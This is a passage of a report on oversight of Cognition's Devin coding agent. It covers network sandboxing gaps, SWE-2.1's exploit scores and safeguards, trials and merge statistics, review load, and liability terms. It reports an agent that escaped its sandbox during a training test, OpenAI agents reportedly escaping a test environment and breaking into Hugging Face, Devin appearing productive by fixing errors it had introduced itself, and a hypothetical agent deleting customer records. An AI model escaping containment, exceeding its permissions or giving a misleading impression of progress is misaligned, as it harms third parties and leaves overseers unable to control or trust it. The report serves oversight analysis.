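Builds are also an exception. In a build, Cognition runs a customer's setup commands and saves the resulting machine as the starting point for later sessions. Only the network restriction, out of the five, applies to builds, and an administrator can give them a looser allowlist or none, even when the enterprise's profile is mandatory. Cognition allows this because setup often requires downloading packages from sites that ordinary sessions don't need. But downloaded packages are one of the dangers Cable describes on laptops, and a harmful package installed during a build could be present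 in every session that starts from it.

Some customers run Devin on their own machines through a product called Outposts. Cognition still enforces the limits on tools, repositories and the GitHub token from its cloud, but it doesn't install network rules on a customer's hardware. It sends the allowlist to the customer's system, and the customer must enforce it. Otherwise the session has whatever internet access the machine has, even under a mandatory profile. A bank that hosts Devin itself for security could end up with weaker network limits than it would have in Cognition's cloud if it misses this step.

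The command-line version of Devin also has weaker network controls. Cognition's *Sandbox* describes its network filtering as "currently unstable". The sandbox is optional unless an administrator requires it, and it doesn't work on Windows. If the sandbox is turned on but can't start, Devin won't run, which is much safer than silently continuing without protection.

### A model that is better at breaking into software

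Agents are also getting better at attacking software, so an outsider who takes one over could do more damage. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (November 24, 2026) announced a coding model that the company trained from an existing model, Kimi K3. On ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, SWE-2.1 scored 80%, compared with 36.1% for its predecessor, SWE-2. On ExploitGym, which requires a working attack from start to finish, it succeeded on 27.3% of tasks through the intended flaw, up from 12.1%. The gain on CWE-Bench, a test of finding flaws, was smaller, from 54% to 65.8%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher than SWE-2.1 on all three tests, so Cognition hasn't given attackers an ability they couldn't find elsewhere.

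SWE-2.1 keeps finding more exploits as it works for hours. This helps an agent track down a difficult flaw, but it is worrying if someone takes over the agent overnight.

During training, Cognition ran a test in which the model tried to escape its sandbox, with an alarm to alert researchers if it succeeded. The company had already searched the sandbox extensively for weaknesses, but the model found new ones four times, and researchers responded immediately each time. The test called for an escape attempt, so it isn't evidence that the model would try to escape on its own, and Cognition doesn't say whether customers' Devin machines shared the weaknesses. Still, Cognition's search missed weaknesses that its own model could find, so customers have good reason to restrict internet access and credentials even when the agent has a separate machine.

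Cognition released SWE-2.1 with safeguards that detect and prevent a narrow set of highly harmful activities while leaving most legitimate work alone, including most defensive work. Cognition describes what the safeguards target but doesn't report how well they work. Some defensive work needs abilities that the safeguards restrict, so Cognition is adding a more permissive version, SWE-2.1 Cyber, to Devin Security, its product for finding and fixing vulnerabilities.

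Cognition argues that AI gives defenders less time to respond, and that security teams already have more known flaws than they can fix. If so, restricting agents too tightly also weakens security, because those flaws stay unfixed longer. The safeguards in SWE-2.1 might stop planted instructions that told Devin to attack another system. They would probably be less effective against an instruction to send a password to an outside address, which takes no hacking skill.

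## Whether human review can ensure reliability and accountability

An agent can also cause trouble without an attacker, by writing code that looks right but isn't. An engineer can reject an obviously broken change in a minute, but one that runs, passes its tests and comes with a confident explanation takes much longer to check, because the engineer has to work out what the code should do before noticing that it does something else. Critics argue that if agents often produce work like this, the engineer's job turns into supervision. If the changes also arrive faster than anyone can examine them, whoever approves them is held accountable for failures they were in no position to prevent.

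Cognition replies that engineers write flawed code too, and that companies should review Devin's work the way they review everyone else's. It agrees with critics that the review workload is growing. It calls code review "the new bottleneck" and offers tools such as Devin Review to help people with it.

Reviewing Devin's code is only partly comparable to reviewing a human engineer's. When an engineer writes a change and a colleague reviews it, two people have thought about it, and the author can usually still explain it a month later. If Devin writes the change, the reviewer may be the only person who has thought about it. The reviewer therefore has to catch more mistakes, and how many more depends on how often Devin is wrong.

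### Early trials

The oldest evidence is now mostly of historical interest. In March 2024, Devin resolved 13.86% of benchmark issues in Cognition's own test. Cognition's launch video "Devin's Upwork Side Hustle" presented Devin as earning money on the freelance marketplace Upwork. According to TweakTown's *World's 'first AI software engineer' fails 85% of its assigned tasks*, the developer Carl Brown objected in April 2024 that Devin hadn't completed the job the client advertised, and had fixed errors that it had itself introduced. The client later released a video supporting him. An agent that repairs its own mistakes looks productive, and a viewer who hasn't read the original request can't easily tell this from progress.

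Customers' first trials went badly too. *Testing Devin* (2024), an account by an engineer at the AI company Liquid AI, describes giving Devin ten tasks on a chat application, at a total cost of $212. Devin fully succeeded only at the simplest task and partly succeeded at one other.

Husain, Flath and Whitaker (2025), in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, describe a longer trial at the research lab Answer.AI. Over a month, they gave Devin 20 tasks that involved starting new projects, doing research, and analyzing or changing existing code. They counted 14 failures, three successes and three inconclusive results. In one success, Devin took about an hour to move data from the note-taking service Notion into a Google spreadsheet, and a person spent only a few minutes on the task.

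Some of Devin's failures were easy to see, such as when it spent more than a day trying to deploy several applications in a way that the hosting service didn't support, and hallucinated features in the process. Others were harder to notice, which is the kind that critics worry about. Devin produced a color theme for a website that appeared to work, but when someone tried to modify it, they found that it did nothing and that the colors on screen came from the default theme. Another team member spent several hours on Devin's attempts at a feature, gave up, and wrote it themselves in about 90 minutes.

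Husain and colleagues also couldn't find a pattern that predicted which tasks would succeed. This may be their most important finding for oversight, since a reviewer who can't tell which changes are risky has to check all of them closely.

The trial was small, and three people at one lab both chose the tasks and judged the results. Some tasks also depended on the lab's own unusual tools. Devin has changed a great deal since then. By April 2025, the Liquid AI engineer was already much more positive. *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (2025) compares using Devin to having three to five interns. The limit was around five because a person still had to finish the interns' work.

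### What a merge proves

Cognition's *Devin's 2025 performance review* reports that customers merged 67% of Devin's pull requests, up from 34% a year earlier. Cognition rated Devin as senior at understanding a codebase but junior at execution, and best at clearly specified tasks that would take a junior engineer four to eight hours. It also wrote that Devin usually does worse when people keep adding instructions after it has started. Some corrections therefore make the result worse, which is awkward for a product that people are supposed to steer as it works.

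Outside researchers have studied merges using AIDev, a dataset of coding agents' pull requests on public GitHub repositories. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) introduced it with 456,535 pull requests, 24,893 of them Devin's, and *AIDev* (2026) describes a version enlarged to 932,791. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) covers only pull requests that were made to fairly popular repositories and had been reviewed or commented on by someone other than their creator. Of these, projects accepted 61.6% of Devin's 2,252 and 68% of GitHub Copilot's 2,194.

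That gap is weak evidence that Copilot was better. The Devin data covers 32 weeks and starts in December 2024, when Devin was new, while the Copilot data covers 11 weeks and starts in May 2025. The mix of work also matters. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) found that projects accept documentation and maintenance changes more often than changes to what the software does, so an agent that mostly corrects documentation will tend to have an acceptance rate that makes it look better than it is.

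A bigger problem is that many merges involve little visible checking. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) analyzes a subset of AIDev in which only 39.7% of agents' pull requests received a review or comment from another account, and 24.2% received a formal review. These figures miss some human checking, because several agents open pull requests through the account of the developer who launched them, and that developer may have read the code.

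More recent figures for Devin come from Amplifying's *Devin*, an outside tracker of public GitHub activity. Between late August and mid-October 2026, users merged 70.4% of Devin's public pull requests, up from 60.3% in the preceding two months. GitHub had no record of review for 86.9% of those merged. In a sample of 120, the median time from opening to merging was 23 minutes. People reviewed 18.3% of merged pull requests across the sampled repositories, but 51.6% in repositories that belonged to companies or had at least ten GitHub stars.

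Many of the changes with no recorded review probably belong to people working alone, who glance at the result and click merge. A missing record doesn't prove that nobody looked, and Amplifying can't see the private repositories where large companies use Devin. But outsiders can learn from a merge only that a person or an automatic rule accepted the code. They can't tell whether a fault will appear three months later, and how much the acceptance says about quality depends on the standards of whoever merged the code.

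Cognition's *Estimating the Productivity of an Autonomous AI Software Engineer* counts a session that opens pull requests as productive if someone merges any of them. Cognition considers this conservative because a session can be useful even when people reject all its code. But the measure would also count a session in which reviewers accepted one small change and rejected three others.

Independent tests would help, but nobody appears to have published a controlled test of Devin in 2026, perhaps partly because of Cognition's contracts. Under its *Master Services Agreement* (2026), last updated on June 8, customers may not "publicly publish benchmarks or performance information about the Services". Its *Platform Terms of Service* (2025), for customers who signed up online, had no such restriction. A company that repeated Answer.AI's trial under the newer agreement would need Cognition's permission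 to publish the results, which makes Cognition's own figures harder to trust.

### A benchmark of mergeability

Cognition has published FrontierCode, a demanding test of the models that power coding agents. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Introducing FrontierCode* that most coding benchmarks check only whether code works. They cite experiments by METR, an independent AI evaluator, in which models that scored well on such benchmarks often wrote code that maintainers wouldn't accept. FrontierCode measures mergeability, or whether a project's maintainers would accept a change.

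More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote the tasks from projects they look after, spending over 40 hours on each. The instructions are deliberately short, so the model has to infer much of what the maintainer wants. Graders check the tests the model wrote, whether it changed more than it should have, and how well the code fits the project. Some criteria are blocking, which means a maintainer would refuse a change that failed any of them, and a solution that fails one scores zero.

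Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released on October 27, has larger tasks and 43% more blocking criteria. Some of these criteria test thoroughness. For example, if the instructions describe a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a parallel part, the model should find and fix both. A test for the reported bug would pass even if the model fixed only that one.

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%, though this isn't the share of its work that maintainers would merge. It must have cleared every blocking criterion at least 45.5% of the time, and probably somewhat more, because a solution that clears them all can still lose points elsewhere. Even so, Cognition concludes that models still struggle to infer what users intend, respect unstated constraints and foresee the long-term effects of their changes, "forcing human intervention".

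Cognition's SWE-2 scored 23.9% in October. A month later, its successor, SWE-2.1, scored 41.3%, and Cognition reported 47.3% for Opus 5.5. The improvement is large enough that any fixed judgment about what agents can't do will soon be outdated.

Cognition sells a coding agent and chose what FrontierCode rewards, so it has an interest in the outcome, but publishing a poor score for its own model makes the results more credible. The benchmark also scores models rather than Devin, which adds planning, browser testing, a review tool and a person who can answer questions. These may well prevent some of the failures, but the benchmark doesn't measure how many.

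The benchmark also gives some support to Cognition's comparison with human code, because it shows that experienced maintainers let faults through too. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project had merged, partly because Cognition's checks kept finding subtle problems in the originals, including a security vulnerability.

### What a clean code change leaves out

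A reviewer could check every line of a pull request correctly and still miss what the agent did while producing it. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to correct a date format. The agent opens a file containing a database password, runs a cleanup command against the wrong database, and deletes some customer records before correcting the format. The pull request shows only the two changed lines, which are correct.

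In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents about how carefully they review the agents' code and actions. (The lead author is Yinan Wu of North Carolina State University, not Cognition's Scott Wu.) Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all generated code, 61% still often approved at least one kind of agent action without close review. The figure was 67% among less careful code reviewers, a difference that could be due to chance. People who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than people who didn't (70% against 43%).

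The 61% is less alarming than it sounds because it includes anyone who often approved even one of seven kinds of action without a close look. This can be sensible when the action is familiar and harmless. Respondents were most careful about secrets and other sensitive files, which 21% often let agents read without close review, and least careful about internet access and connected tools, at 36%.

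Wu and colleagues recruited mainly through LinkedIn and Prolific, a paid survey service, and didn't try to get a representative sample. They discarded 380 of 583 submissions, mostly because people had finished implausibly fast. Respondents described their own habits, and 79% of them used Claude Code, so the results apply only loosely to Devin. Engineers who use Devin's cloud version have fewer chances to approve something carelessly, and they depend more on limits set in advance and on someone reading the session log. Only 20% of respondents said they logged or audited what their agents did.

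The survey supports the critics more directly on code review. Half the respondents said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand, because rewriting it would take too long, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with what agents produce. Most also said that agents had reduced their workload, which they evidently think is worth the weaker review.

### When the number of changes grows

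If reviewers catch the same share of defects, more defects get through as the number of pull requests rises. For example, a hypothetical team receives 200 pull requests a month. If 5% have a serious defect and reviewers catch 70% of those, three of the ten defective changes get through. If agents raise the total to 900 and the rates stay the same, 13 or 14 of the 45 defective changes get through.

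| Pull requests a month | What happens in review | Serious defects | Defects that get through |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | Reviewers catch 70% | 10 | 3 |
| 900 | Reviewers catch 70% | 45 | 13 or 14 |
| 900 | Tired reviewers catch 50% | 45 | 22 or 23 |
| 900 | A tool catches half, then reviewers catch 70% of the rest | 45 | About 7 |
| 900 | A tool catches half, then reviewers relax and catch 50% of the rest | 45 | About 11 |

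Cognition could fairly point out that the defect rate per change is the same in the first two rows, and that the team gets 4.5 times as many changes. That might be a good trade-off for an internal dashboard. A company running a payment system probably cares more about the total number of failures, and its reviewers would have to catch 93% of defects to keep that total at three.

Reviewers would also need enough time. At 20 minutes each, 200 reviews take about 67 hours a month, and 900 take 300 hours, which is nearly two full-time jobs. If the team adds no reviewers, each of the 900 changes gets less than five minutes, so the 50% in the third row is plausible.

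Automated review is the most promising solution, and Cognition is right to work on it. The last two rows are based on the assumption that people are as good at finding the defects a tool misses as they are at finding others. This is optimistic, since the missed defects may be the subtle ones. Customers of Devin Review would have to measure how often it misses defects in their own code.

### Who answers for a mistake

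Cognition's documentation asks customers to review Devin's code and use branch protection. Under its *Master Services Agreement*, customers must judge whether Devin's output suits their purpose and where a person should review it. Cognition disclaims all liability for what happens if they accept the output or fail to review it. It provides the service "as is", without promising that it is secure or free of errors.

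The agreement defines output to include "actions" as well as code. The definition in Cognition's January *Enterprise Terms of Service* (2026) didn't mention actions. Customers must evaluate output before they use or share it, which makes sense for a pull request, because its changes stay separate until someone merges them. But a command that Devin runs on its own has already taken effect by the time anyone can evaluate it, so in practice customers can meet this responsibility for actions only by restricting Devin beforehand.

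The January terms also capped each side's total liability at the fees the customer had paid over the previous twelve months, and excluded liability for lost business and data security breaches. Under those terms, a customer that paid $200,000 a year and lost $5 million in an outage could have recovered at most $200,000, and probably much less. Large customers may negotiate better terms in their order forms.

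Software companies commonly limit their liability in this way, and it is reasonable for customers to bear much of the risk because they control the repository, the credentials and the merge rules. But Cognition designs the defaults and encourages customers to let agents do more before a person reviews the agents' work. Autoapprover, for example, can approve a change without a person. Because Cognition labels it a beta product, the agreement's limited warranties and its promise to defend customers against intellectual property claims don't apply to it.

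At the customer's company, responsibility tends to fall on the engineer whose name is on the change. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 46% worried about being held responsible for code they didn't fully understand or no longer felt was theirs. An engineer with five minutes per review has good reason to worry. The manager who set that pace made the more important decision, but the repository's history records only the engineer's approval.

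These contracts also can't settle what a company owes to anyone who didn't sign them. A recent lawsuit addresses that question, though it doesn't involve Cognition. On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI after its agents escaped a test environment in July and broke into another AI company, Hugging Face. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the state's attorney general calls OpenAI a public nuisance and wants a court to make it change its practices and give up profits from them. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

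In Congress, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in Transformer. The company that built the model would then be responsible even when a customer had chosen the agent's permissions and nobody had reviewed its work.
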